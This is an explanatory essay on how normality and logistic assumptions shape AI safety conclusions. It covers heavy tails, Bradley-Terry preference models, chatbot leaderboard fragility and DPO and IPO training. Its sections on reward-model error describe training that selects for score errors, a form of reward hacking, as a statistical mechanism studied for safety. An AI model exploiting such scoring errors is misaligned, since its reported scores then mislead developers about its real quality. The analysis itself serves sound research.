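# Hidden normality assumptions in AI safety arguments, and which conclusions depend on them

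## What is a normality assumption, and how can it decide a conclusion?

A normality assumption is the premise, stated or unstated, that random variation in some quantity follows the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. AI safety researchers make such assumptions when they learn scores from human judgements, put error bars on test results, estimate the odds of failures too rare to observe, and forecast when powerful systems will arrive. Often they use a similar curve instead, such as the logistic, or assume that the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. They tend not to mention the choice, because the common curves look much alike over the range where most observations fall.

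They can differ greatly outside that range. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) tabulates the normal curve beside a Student t curve with ten degrees of freedom, which has the same bell shape but slightly thicker edges. The chance of landing more than one unit from the centre (one standard deviation of the normal curve, the usual measure of spread) is 32% under the normal and 34% under the Student t. Beyond five units, the chances are 5.7 in ten million and 5.4 in ten thousand, almost a thousandfold difference. Someone with a hundred observations could rarely tell which curve produced them, so their estimate of how often a five-unit error will occur depends almost entirely on which curve they assumed.

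### The curves and their tails

The tail of a distribution is the chance of exceeding a value x, as x grows large. The formulas below describe each curve in its standard form, centred on zero with a scale of one. The exceptions are the log-normal, which has a median of one, and the power law, which starts at a minimum value m.

| Distribution | Description | Chance of exceeding a large x | Tail |
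|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The bell curve | ≈ e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π)) | Light |
| Gumbel | Typical shape for the largest of many normal or exponential draws | ≈ e^(−x) | Light |
| Logistic | Its cumulative form is the S-shaped function 1/(1+e^(−x)) | 1/(1+e^x) ≈ e^(−x) | Light |
| Laplace | Two exponential curves back to back | ½ e^(−x) | Light |
| Log-normal | The logarithm is normal, with standard deviation σ | ≈ σ e^(−(ln x)²/2σ²) / (ln x · √(2π)) | Heavy |
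| Student t | Bell-shaped centre, power-law edges; ν degrees of freedom | ≈ C x^(−ν), with C depending on ν | Heavy, index ν |
| Cauchy | The Student t with ν = 1 | ≈ 1/(πx) | Heavy, index 1 |
| Power law (Pareto) | A straight line when both axes are logarithmic | (x/m)^(−a) | Heavy, index a |

A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, and light otherwise. Equivalently, a tail is heavy if its product with e^(tx) grows without limit for every positive t, however small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a study of what happens when training exploits errors in a score, uses this definition and notes that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, the cause is usually one extreme value rather than two equally large ones. For a power law, the tail index a measures the severity, with a smaller index meaning a heavier tail.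 The variance is infinite at an index of 2 or below, and the mean is also infinite at 1 or below. Some writers reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance, which excludes the log-normal, although it is heavy-tailed under the definition above.

The logistic distribution has heavier tails than the normal but is still light-tailed. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives its variance as π²/3, so its standard deviation is about 1.8, and it has to be rescaled for a fair comparison with the standard normal. After rescaling, the two cumulative probabilities never differ by more than 0.023. However, the logistic puts about 400 times as much probability above five standard deviations as the normal does, and about 19,000 times as much above six. It is light-tailed because its tail decays exponentially, shrinking by a factor of about six with each further standard deviation.

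Replacing a logistic distribution with a normal one hardly matters in the middle of the data. *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis* (2026), a paper on pooling the results of medical trials, includes simulated trials whose yes-or-no outcomes came from a hidden variable with either logistic or normal errors. A method built on the logistic recovered the true variation between trials closely in both cases, with slightly more bias when the errors were normal. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) derives that coefficients fitted with the normal curve are roughly 0.625 times those fitted with the logistic, which amounts to a change of units. Replacing a logistic with a normal is therefore a weak robustness check, because a conclusion that passes it can still fail under a Student t.

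Logarithms can cause the opposite mistake, because whether a quantity is normally distributed depends on the scale used to measure it. An analyst who draws a bell curve over the logarithm of a cost, a duration or a death toll may think the choice is conservative, but the quantity itself is then log-normal, which is heavy-tailed. Its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential because (ln x)² grows more slowly than any positive multiple of x. If the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is one order of magnitude, the mean is about 14 times the median. Similarly, the logarithm of a power-law quantity has an exponential tail, so errors that look moderate on a logarithmic plot can be extreme in the original units.

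### When the central limit theorem supplies the bell curve

The assumption of a normal curve is usually defended with the central limit theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite variance σ². As n grows, the distribution of the sum of n draws, divided by √n, approaches a normal curve with variance σ². The original distribution can have almost any shape. Lyon's *Why are Normal Distributions Normal?* shows that the sum of only four draws from a flat distribution between −1 and 1 already looks very close to normal.

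Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Explains Why Bell Curves Are Everywhere* (2026) says the central limit theorem needs many independent samples. A national poll taken in one small town fails no matter how many people answer. A more general version of the theorem, which Lyon also sets out, allows the parts to have different distributions as long as no part's variance is large compared with the total. Some dependence is also tolerable, but *Central Limit Theorem(s)* puts the limit at correlations strong enough for a fluctuation in one term to shift all the others permanently.

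The theorem in this form does not apply if the variance is infinite. Sums of power-law quantities with an index below 2 instead approach Lévy-stable distributions, which also have heavy tails. For the Cauchy distribution, an extreme case in common use, the average of a thousand draws is exactly as spread out as a single draw.

Even when the variance is finite, a sum of random terms becomes approximately normal near its centre long before it does in its tails. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a technical book on extreme events, reports that a sum of n power-law terms becomes normal only within about √(n ln n) of its centre. The sum's standard deviation grows as √n, so this band reaches roughly √(ln n) standard deviations, which is 2.6 for a thousand terms and 3.7 for a million. Beyond the band, the sum keeps the power-law tail of its terms. The central limit theorem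 can therefore justify a 95% interval but not a five-sigma probability computed from the same data.

There is still a serious case for using the normal distribution as a default. The mathematicians Gnedenko and Kolmogorov observed that sums converge to a normal distribution under very general restrictions, whereas convergence to any other limit requires special properties. Taleb quotes this passage in his book to dispute its use, arguing that convergence may be too slow to matter because real samples are finite and may be nowhere near the limit. Lyon makes the more basic objection that scientists often invoke the central limit theorem without identifying any quantities that add up. The strength of a steel component, for example, depends on its alloy, heat treatment and machining, which do not sum to a strength. Where causes multiply, the same theorem applied to logarithms yields a log-normal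 distribution. Lyon cites a survey by Limpert and colleagues that found no original measurements that a normal curve fitted and a log-normal did not.

Even careful analysts can mistake other distributions for normal ones. Lyon recounts that in 1873 Charles Peirce analysed 24 sets of about 500 reaction times and judged every set normal. Wilson and Hilferty reanalysed the data in 1929 and found that none of the sets was normal.

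In AI, a normality assumption is harder to justify for single values than for averages. The average score on a test of several thousand separate questions can reasonably be assumed to follow a normal curve, provided the questions do not come in related clusters. But when a model scores a single answer, the error in that score may not be a sum of many small independent parts, so there is no similar reason to assume it is normal.

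### How a tail reaches a conclusion

One route is through AI training itself. Preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a language model and a collection of judgements about its answers, commonly of the form "A is better than B". Developers use the judgements to fit a reward model, which assigns a score to any answer. They then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), where Q is the original distribution over answers and P is the new one. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the distribution hasn't changed. A model that gave only answers from the top 1% of its original output, in their original proportions, would have moved by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Training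 maximises the expected score minus β times this divergence, where developers choose β and a larger β allows less drift.

Selecting for a high score also selects for error. Suppose the score is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is an independent error. If both are standard normal, the expected true value among answers that score 10 is 5, because value and error contribute equally on average. If the error instead has a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the expected true value is about 0.4 among answers that score 10 and about 0.2 among those that score 20. A very high score is then evidence of an unusually large error, and more selection makes the result worse. Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Under their conditions, as the score threshold rises, the expected true value grows without limit if the error is light-tailed enough,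 and falls back to its average without selection if the error is heavy-tailed enough.

Sample averages can also mislead. In a log-normal example from *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), 85% of observations lie below the mean, and half lie below 13% of it. Most samples from such a distribution will understate the mean because they lack the rare, large values that raise it. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculated how many observations are needed to estimate a mean as reliably as 30 observations from a normal distribution. The answer is 120 for a Student t with three degrees of freedom and 543 for a one-sided power law with the same tail index. At an index near 1.14, which matches the saying that 20% of people hold 80% of the wealth, Taleb's answer exceeds a billion, and *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* gives 10^14 for a nearly identical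 index. The difference has no practical importance, since both numbers are far larger than any sample people collect.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) warn in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that two fitted curves can be indistinguishable where there are data and still give enormously different frequencies for rare events such as large earthquakes. Physicists have met the same doubt about extrapolating to small probabilities, because by convention they announce a discovery only at five sigma. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) reports that statisticians think an assumed distribution very rarely describes reality that far into the tail. The paper partially defends the convention on the grounds that counts of particle events often follow a known law, the Poisson distribution, so their small tail probabilities may be meaningful. It concedes that this defence is weaker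 for systematic effects, such as a miscalibrated instrument, whose assumed size and shape are partly a matter of judgement.

The shape of a distribution's tails can also determine how wide an interval must be. Under a normal curve, 95% of errors fall within 1.96 standard deviations, and most published error bars rely on that figure. Bailey tested it on 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined stated uncertainty. To contain 95% of the differences, the interval had to reach 3.5 stated uncertainties in medicine, 3.7 in particle physics, 4.0 in nuclear physics and 9.0 in comparisons between laboratories. Student t curves with two or three degrees of freedom fit the data reasonably well, but normal curves did not. A Student t curve can arise even when each error is normal, if the researcher has misjudged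 the error's size by a random factor. Bailey attributes much of the excess of large differences to mistakes and unanticipated systematic effects, which collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce.

### Where the tail matters little

A score confined to a narrow range cannot take extreme values. If a test marks each answer 0 or 1, the variance of a mark is at most one quarter, and the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent questions is at most 1.6 percentage points, whatever process produces the answers. A bound helps only if it is tight. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward model with a finite input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores are bounded and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. But if the bound is far from typical scores and a heavy-tailed curve describes the scores well up to it, the practical consequences are the same as if there were no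 bound.

Medians are also safe. The median of 100 Cauchy draws typically lands within about 0.16 of the true centre, while their mean varies as much as a single draw. Taking logarithms does not change which observation is in the middle, so a forecast of only the median avoids much of the trouble with scales. The same holds for yes-or-no questions. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* observes that one can estimate the chance of passing a given level even when the average cannot be estimated.

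*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* objects that a measure that ignores extreme observations may be stable because it is uninformative, and that it doesn't help estimate expected losses. Whether this objection matters depends on the question. The median, for example, is the right quantity for the typical time a task takes, but not for the expected number of deaths in a disaster.

### Measuring a tail

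The simplest check is a quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot, which plots each observation against the value expected at the same rank under the assumed curve. A straight line means the two agree. If the points bend upwards at the right-hand end, the largest observations are larger than expected under that curve. It is useful to plot against an exponential curve as well as a normal one, because a sample can have heavier tails than a normal distribution and still be light-tailed, as the logistic distribution is. Kwa and colleagues used both plots on reward model scores.

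The Hill estimator puts a number on the tail. It assumes that the upper part of the data follows a power law, takes the k largest values, and compares each with a threshold u, the next largest value. The estimated index is k divided by the sum of ln(x/u). Suppose the five largest values in a sample are 60, 30, 20, 15 and 12, and the sixth is 10. The logarithms of 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 sum to 4.17, so the estimate is 5/4.17, or 1.20. Its standard error is the estimate divided by √k, here 0.54. Two standard errors either way run from about 0.1 to 2.3, a range that includes both an infinite mean and a finite variance. (Clauset and colleagues write the exponent of the density instead, which is the tail index plus one, so published figures need checking before anyone compares them.)

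The choice of k is the weak point. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) explains that too small a k gives a noisy estimate, while too large a k biases it by including observations from the body of the distribution. Large samples do not solve this problem. In simulations of 10,000 draws from Lévy-stable distributions, *Levy-stable distributions revisited* found that the Hill estimator overstates the index when the true value is close to 2. An estimate just above 2 may therefore seem to prove that the variance is finite when it is infinite.

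The peaks-over-threshold method is more flexible because it does not assume a power law. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability of an excess greater than y is (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ). Here β is the scale and ξ determines the shape of the tail. A positive ξ means a power law with index 1/ξ, zero means an exponential, and a negative ξ means that the quantity has an upper limit. Suppose 1% of observations exceed the threshold and β is 1. The chance of exceeding the threshold by 10 or more is then 0.45 in a million if ξ is zero, and 67 in a million if ξ is 0.25, so small errors in ξ cause large errors in the estimated probability. *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) concludes that no threshold is best for every purpose, since an insurer setting a premium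 may reject a bias that someone estimating a risk measure would accept in return for less noise. A ξ of zero also does not rule out a heavy tail, because the log-normal has one and still approaches ξ = 0 at very high thresholds.

Clauset and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test to compare two candidate curves directly. They fit both curves to the data above a threshold, take the difference between the logarithms of their probability densities at each observation, and add up these differences. The sign of the total indicates which curve fits better. The test then compares the size of the total with how much it would fluctuate by chance. If the total is small by comparison, the data are not enough to choose between the curves, a result that a simple goodness-of-fit test never gives.

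That verdict is common when the candidates are a log-normal and a power law. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal is a parabola, but a short piece of a wide parabola looks straight. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values above 15 from each of three distributions: a power law, an exponential, and a log-normal with σ = 2. All three samples looked roughly straight on such a plot, and at that size their goodness-of-fit test could not reject the power law for any of them. The log-normal is hard to tell apart because its slope steepens only from about −1.6 at x = 15 to −2.2 at x = 150, and a sample of 100 has few points at the far end to show the bend. They then tested 24 real data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, and they could rule out the log-normal in only one of the 24.

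How much this matters is disputed. Taleb thinks the old debate over whether wealth follows a log-normal or a power law has little practical significance, because a log-normal with a large σ behaves much like a power law (with a small σ, it behaves like a normal). Clauset and colleagues had already argued that the difference can be huge once someone extrapolates. Each is right over a different range, because the two curves are interchangeable within the observed data and diverge beyond it.

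### Auditing an assumed curve

These tools combine into a procedure that works for any quantitative argument:

1. Find the assumption, including any that a formula or a logarithmic scale brings in silently.
2. Name the quantity in the conclusion that depends on it: a selected maximum, a mean, a small probability, the width of an interval, or something safer such as a median.
3. Replace the curve with a plausible heavier one.
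4. Recompute the quantity.
5. Ask what data support either curve, and whether those data reach as far out as the conclusion does.

In a well-known example from finance, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained heavy losses at one of the bank's hedge funds in August 2007 by citing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". He tacitly assumed that daily losses follow a normal curve, and the probability of an extreme day depends on that assumption. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated that under a normal curve one such day would be expected about once in 10^135 years. They concluded that the bank had been either unbelievably unlucky or incompetent.

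Dowd and colleagues also considered the reply that real losses have heavy tails, and dismissed it. They argued that even if the true probability were 10^100 times larger, the event would remain impossible in practice. Recalculating with a heavier tail does not support this for a single loss. Taleb describes a tail index of three as commonly noticed in finance. A Student t curve with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, produces a one-day loss of 25 standard deviations about once in 300 years of trading. That is rare, but a large bank with many funds might well see one. Losses "several days in a row" are much harder to explain this way. If the days are independent, the same curve produces two such losses in succession only once in 20 million years. A run of them therefore points to dependence between one day and the next, or to a standard deviation that the bank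 had estimated in calmer times.

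## What does the logistic curve assume about human judgements, and can data tell it from other curves?

Developers who train AI on human preferences and websites that rank chatbots by public vote turn judgements such as "A is better than B" into scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, in which A wins with probability 1/(1+e^(−d)) if its score is d higher than B's. This formula is the logistic curve, and statisticians call a curve used in this way a link function. Choosing a link function amounts to making an assumption about random error in human judgement, although the formula has no error term.

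### Where the curve comes from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people perceive options with some random error and pick whichever seems better at that moment. If options A and B have true scores a and b, the judge perceives a + X and b + Y, where X and Y are noise, and prefers A when a + X is larger. The chance that A wins is therefore the chance that Y − X is less than a − b, so the link function is the cumulative distribution function of Y − X.

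Thurstone assumed normal noise. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so his link function is the cumulative normal curve. The Bradley-Terry model follows instead if each noise term has a Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative probability is exp(−e^(−x)). To derive it, write d for a − b and fix the noise on A at x. B then loses if its own noise is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−(x+d))). Averaging over all values of x gives

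P(A wins) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)) · exp(−e^(−(x+d))) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1+e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1+e^(−d)).

The statistician Hal Stern devised a family of models that connects the logistic and normal curves. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes it as a race in which two players score points at random, each at a constant rate, and the first to reach s points wins. If s is 1, the link function is exactly logistic. As s grows, the better player wins more reliably, and once the scores are rescaled to allow for this, the curve approaches the normal. A logistic curve suits a contest that one random event can decide, while a normal curve suits one in which many small events add up. It is not clear which better describes a person choosing between two essays.

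Luce's choice axiom, proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, seems to offer a more principled reason for the logistic. It requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same whatever else is on offer. The chance of picking A from three options is then e^a/(e^a + e^b + e^c). Holman and Marley showed that independent Gumbel noise produces choices of this kind. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, and people choose among three or more options, only the Gumbel satisfies the axiom. For choices between pairs, other distributions work equally well, because these choices depend only on the distribution of the difference between two noise terms, which can be the same for different kinds of noise (Yellott 1980, *Generalized Thurstone Models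 for Ranking*).

Flipping the Gumbel distribution left to right, for example, still makes the difference between two noise terms logistic. Suppose judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, prefer A to C 80% of the time, and have no preference between B and C. With Gumbel noise they would pick A from all three 67% of the time, and with the flipped version 71%. No number of pairwise votes could show which is correct. A perfect Bradley-Terry fit is therefore not evidence of Gumbel noise, and predicting choices among three or more answers requires a further assumption about the noise.

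Some recent reward models drop the Gumbel assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to give a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, so the distribution can have two peaks when annotators are divided over an answer. It reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. However, the baselines in its main comparison were built on different language models, so the gains may not come from how it models noise.

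### The same gaps under three curves

Chess ratings show how much the choice of curve can matter. When Arpad Elo designed his rating system, he assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200√2, or about 283. The logistic version instead sets the odds at ten to one for a gap of 400 points, so the weaker player wins with probability 1/(1+10^(d/400)), where d is the rating gap. One unit of Bradley-Terry score equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

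The table adds a heavy-tailed alternative, a Cauchy curve with the same slope as the logistic where the players are equal. It ignores draws.

| Link function | Weaker side wins at 400 points | At 800 points | At 1,200 points | Gap implied by a 99% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 798 points |
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.23% | 0.001% | 658 points |
| Cauchy | 16% | 8.6% | 5.8% | 7,038 points |

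The logistic, normal and Cauchy curves nearly agree for players of similar strength. A 60% win rate implies a gap of 70 points under the logistic and 72 under the other two. But at a gap of 1,200 points, the weaker player wins about one game in 1,000 under the logistic, one in 90,000 under the normal and one in 17 under the Cauchy.

Carelessness alone could make human votes resemble the Cauchy row. If a tenth of voters click at random, the worse answer wins at least 5% of the time, however bad it is. The logistic and normal curves can't represent this minimum, because both fall towards zero as the gap grows.

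### Why data rarely settle the choice

Testing a curve requires chains of comparisons, because with a single pair of options, some gap between their scores will always reproduce the observed win rate. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 84.5% of the time under the logistic, 85.3% under the normal and 80.8% under the Cauchy. Even if the first two rates were known exactly, the difference between the logistic and the normal would reach two standard errors only after about 8,000 comparisons of A with C. More lopsided chains are more informative. If both rates are 90%, C should beat A 1.2% of the time under the logistic and 0.5% under the normal, and about 1,000 comparisons are enough.

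This is why older studies found that the choice made no difference. In *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), Stern fitted the race models to several sets of sports results and found almost identical fits across the family. He concluded that the models are virtually equivalent at the sample sizes usual in practice. The family runs from the logistic towards the normal, so this finding does not extend to a heavy-tailed curve like the Cauchy.

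Chess organisations have more data and have chosen different curves. The US Chess Federation replaced Elo's normal curve with the logistic because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. FIDE, the international federation, kept a table based on the normal curve.

A large comparison of rating systems, *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025), does not clearly favour either curve. It tested several systems on eight sets of results, including Glicko, which uses a logistic curve, and TrueSkill, which uses a normal one. Both also track how uncertain each rating is. It scored predictions by average log loss, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. Over 11.6 million online chess games, TrueSkill scored 0.631 and Glicko 0.635. TrueSkill also did better on Go, tennis, Scrabble and renju, while Glicko did better on StarCraft, Hearthstone and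 votes about chatbots, where it scored 0.6602 to TrueSkill's 0.6611. These results are compatible with the US federation's reason for switching, because online chess mostly pairs players of similar rank, so an average over all games reveals little about how well each curve predicts mismatches.

Tang and colleagues also tested the Bradley-Terry model itself and rejected it on all eight data sets. They checked whether its predictions improved when they gave it extra information that should be useless if the model is true. On the chatbot votes, their standard version of this test did not reject the model, but other versions did, including one that can detect cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These rejections don't show that the logistic curve is wrong, because cycles or changes in skill over time would violate the model under any curve. The violations also had little practical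 effect, since a more flexible system that gives each chatbot several numbers instead of one predicted the votes no better than Elo did.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, tested the logistic and normal curves separately on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They fitted scores to half of the votes, measured the misfit on the other half, and repeated this with many random splits. If a model were correct, its misfit should exceed their threshold in about 5% of splits. The logistic curve's misfit exceeded it in about 10% of splits for small groups of chatbots and around 60% for the 21 chatbots that appeared most often. The normal curve's misfit also grew with group size.

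Both curves fail in much the same way, so the problem probably lies in something they share. One candidate is the assumption that the order of the answers makes no difference, which the models Makur and Singh tested all make, even though the two kept track of which answer appeared first. A larger group also gives the test more power to detect small deviations, so part of the increase may reflect better detection rather than a worse fit.

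Another approach is to learn the curve from the data. Yamasaki's method starts with the logistic, fits the scores, replaces the curve with the non-decreasing one that best matches the results, and then repeats the last two steps. In simulations where the true curve was a Cauchy and each pair played 25 matches, this improved the agreement between predicted and actual winners only slightly, from roughly 0.79 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the simulations hardly tested the tail, because the players' true scores came from a standard normal distribution and fewer than 1% of pairs were more than four units apart. On real football and baseball results, the method helped mainly when data were scarce. Yamasaki attributes the same pattern in the simulations to overfitting by the ordinary model, not to a wrong curve. The method helped more widely on tennis, where a wrong curve may have been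 part of the cause.

### What a wrong curve leaves intact

Bradley-Terry scores can rank options correctly even if the logistic curve is wrong. Tang and colleagues prove that the scores put options in the same order as their average win rates if there are enough data and every option faces the same mix of opponents. At the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. When all options face the same mix of opponents, the predicted average rises with the option's score, so the two orders match. If the true curve is also increasing and the same for all pairs, a stronger option does at least as well against every opponent, so the order by win rate is the true order.

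The condition about opponents is essential. Suppose A beats M 88% of the time. B has never met M, but B beats X 75% of the time and X beats M 75% of the time. Under the logistic, odds multiply along a chain, so B's odds against M are 3 × 3, or nine to one. That is a 90% win rate, which puts B above A. If the true curve is a Cauchy, B would beat M only 85% of the time, and A would beat B 65% of the time. The ranking fitted with the logistic is then wrong, and more votes on the same pairs will not correct it.

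Real pairings are often uneven. In the chatbot votes that Tang and colleagues studied, the two opponents' ratings had a correlation of 0.37, so strong chatbots tended to meet other strong ones. In the paper's five-player example, which has no single common curve, uneven pairing reverses the order of two players even though the confidence intervals around their scores do not overlap. Narrow confidence intervals therefore do not rule out a reversed ranking.

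A second group of results concerns scores built from features, such as a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of accuracy, politeness and length. Paul Ruud in 1983, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan in 1989, showed that fitting the wrong link function can still recover the weights up to a common factor. If accuracy counts three times as much as politeness, the fitted weights will show the same ratio in a large enough sample. The theorem requires that the outcome depend on the features only through the weighted sum, and that the average value of each feature be a linear function of that sum. Jointly normal features meet the second requirement. Leaderboard data generally do not, because the only "features" of a vote are the identities of the two chatbots. The theorem also doesn't cover a large neural network, because its score isn't a weighted sum of fixed features.

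Score gaps and predicted upsets do depend on the choice of curve. In the table above, a 99% win rate corresponds to a gap of 658 points under one curve and 7,038 under another. Random votes also distort the gaps. If a tenth of votes are random clicks, even a flawless chatbot beats a hopeless one only 95% of the time, and a logistic fit to that pair gives a gap of 511 points however large the true difference is. This matters more for a reward model than for a league table, because training uses the size of the gaps as well as the order of the scores.

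### Leaderboards: the curve or the sample?

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader of a chatbot ranking. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough. In those two votes, the second-placed chatbot, a version of GPT-4, lost to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it overtook the leader, another version of GPT-4. The search for influential votes uses an approximation, but the researchers confirmed the reversal by refitting the scores without the two votes.

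The logistic limits how much any one upset can change a rating, though it may seem responsible here because the curves disagree most about upsets of this kind. Under Elo's updating rule, a player's rating changes after each game by K times the difference between the actual result and the one the logistic predicts, where K is a constant, usually between 10 and 40. With K at 20, a player who loses to an equal drops 10 points, and one who loses to someone 800 points weaker drops 19.8. No defeat can therefore lower a rating by more than twice as much as a defeat by an equal.

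The corresponding ratio for an 800-point upset is 3.9 under the normal curve, and it keeps growing with the gap. Under the Cauchy it is only 0.4, because bizarre results are common under that curve and carry little information. A Cauchy link would therefore have reduced the influence of the two votes, but probably not made the lead secure, because the top two chatbots were almost tied and a few votes can reverse a near-tie under any curve. Two upsets with double weight have roughly the same effect as four ordinary defeats, so removing about four ordinary votes should also have changed the leader.

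Sampling error is separate from this worst-case test. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the same votes at random, about 575 of them, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it kept first place in 97. They also tried the website's more cautious ranking, which treats chatbots as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. Removing 29 chosen votes, still only 0.05% of the total, was then enough to change the group in first place. The intervals describe how scores vary between random samples, not the effect of deliberately removing the most damaging votes.

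Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a similar ranking, so this fragility isn't limited to chatbots or public voting. MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, was less fragile, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions explain the difference. MT-bench also covered only six chatbots, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

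More votes reduce sampling error but don't correct a wrong curve. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by defining scores directly from the probability that each chatbot beats each other one. The simplest, the Borda score, is a chatbot's average win probability against all the others. Another, rank centrality, is the share of time a person would spend with each chatbot if they kept switching between chatbots according to these probabilities. Neither score assumes a link function. The framework can also produce Bradley-Terry scores by finding the scores whose differences best match the observed log-odds. These remain well defined when the Bradley-Terry model is false.

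Without a curve, the data must supply what the curve would have filled in. The largest chatbot data set in Tang and colleagues has about 1.5 million votes on 129 chatbots, an average of 181 votes for each possible pair. If the weaker chatbot in a pair wins 1% of the time, 181 votes will include about two upsets, too few to measure the rate with any precision. Frauen and colleagues use machine learning or an AI judge to predict the missing votes, then use the human votes to correct for bias in those predictions. Their method still requires every pair to have some chance of being compared. A Borda ranking, which is based on average win rates, also depends on which chatbots are included, so two chatbots can swap places when a third joins, even if no one changes their mind about either.

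## Which conclusions about training on preferences change when the noise model is wrong?

Developers who train a language model on preferences tend to expect the model to stay near its starting point, its reward to reflect what people value on average, biases in the data to predict biases in the reward, and people's choices to reveal their goals. Each expectation is reasonable if the Bradley-Terry model is true. Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic curve, but it also assumes that each answer has the same score for every judge and that any remaining disagreement is independent noise. Replacing the curve leaves the other two assumptions in place, and they often cause bigger problems.

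### Does the KL penalty keep a model near its starting point?

When training reaches the best trade-off between score and KL penalty, the odds of giving answer A rather than B equal the original odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is A's score minus B's and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore restrains the model only while d is finite. If the noise is logistic, d is ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of judges who prefer A, so d grows without limit as p approaches 1. If every judge prefers A, the penalty has no effect, and the trained model never gives B, however large β is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without a penalty, the best policy is always to give the highest-scoring answer.

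Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identified this problem in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model without a separate reward model, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). DPO scores answer y as β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained and original models give that answer. It adjusts the trained model until these scores fit the judgements under the logistic curve. Unanimous judgements are common in practice because few people see each pair of answers. When only one person judges a pair, the result is always unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three judges will all choose A about half the time.

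In one test, the researchers used three answers and one judgement per pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. DPO learned to give A every time, at every penalty strength they tried. They argue that ordinary training with a reward model is less prone to this, because developers regularise the reward model and it never fits the data perfectly, which keeps its scores finite.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the win rate. It maximises the average chance of beating an answer drawn from the comparison data, minus the same penalty. With two equally common answers, their scores differ by p − ½, which can't exceed ½. In practice, IPO uses a squared error to move each judged pair's log-odds, relative to the original model, towards 1/(2β). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says this squared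 error keeps the odds near their original values, which DPO's loss does not do.

The table gives the odds of A against B after training, starting from even odds with β = 1. The first three columns of results use score gaps fitted with the curves compared in the previous section, on the same scale.

| Judges who prefer A | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 | 1.35 to 1 |
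| 99% | 99 to 1 | 44 to 1 | about 10^17.6 to 1 | 1.63 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 153 to 1 | about 10^176 to 1 | 1.65 to 1 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 1.65 to 1 |

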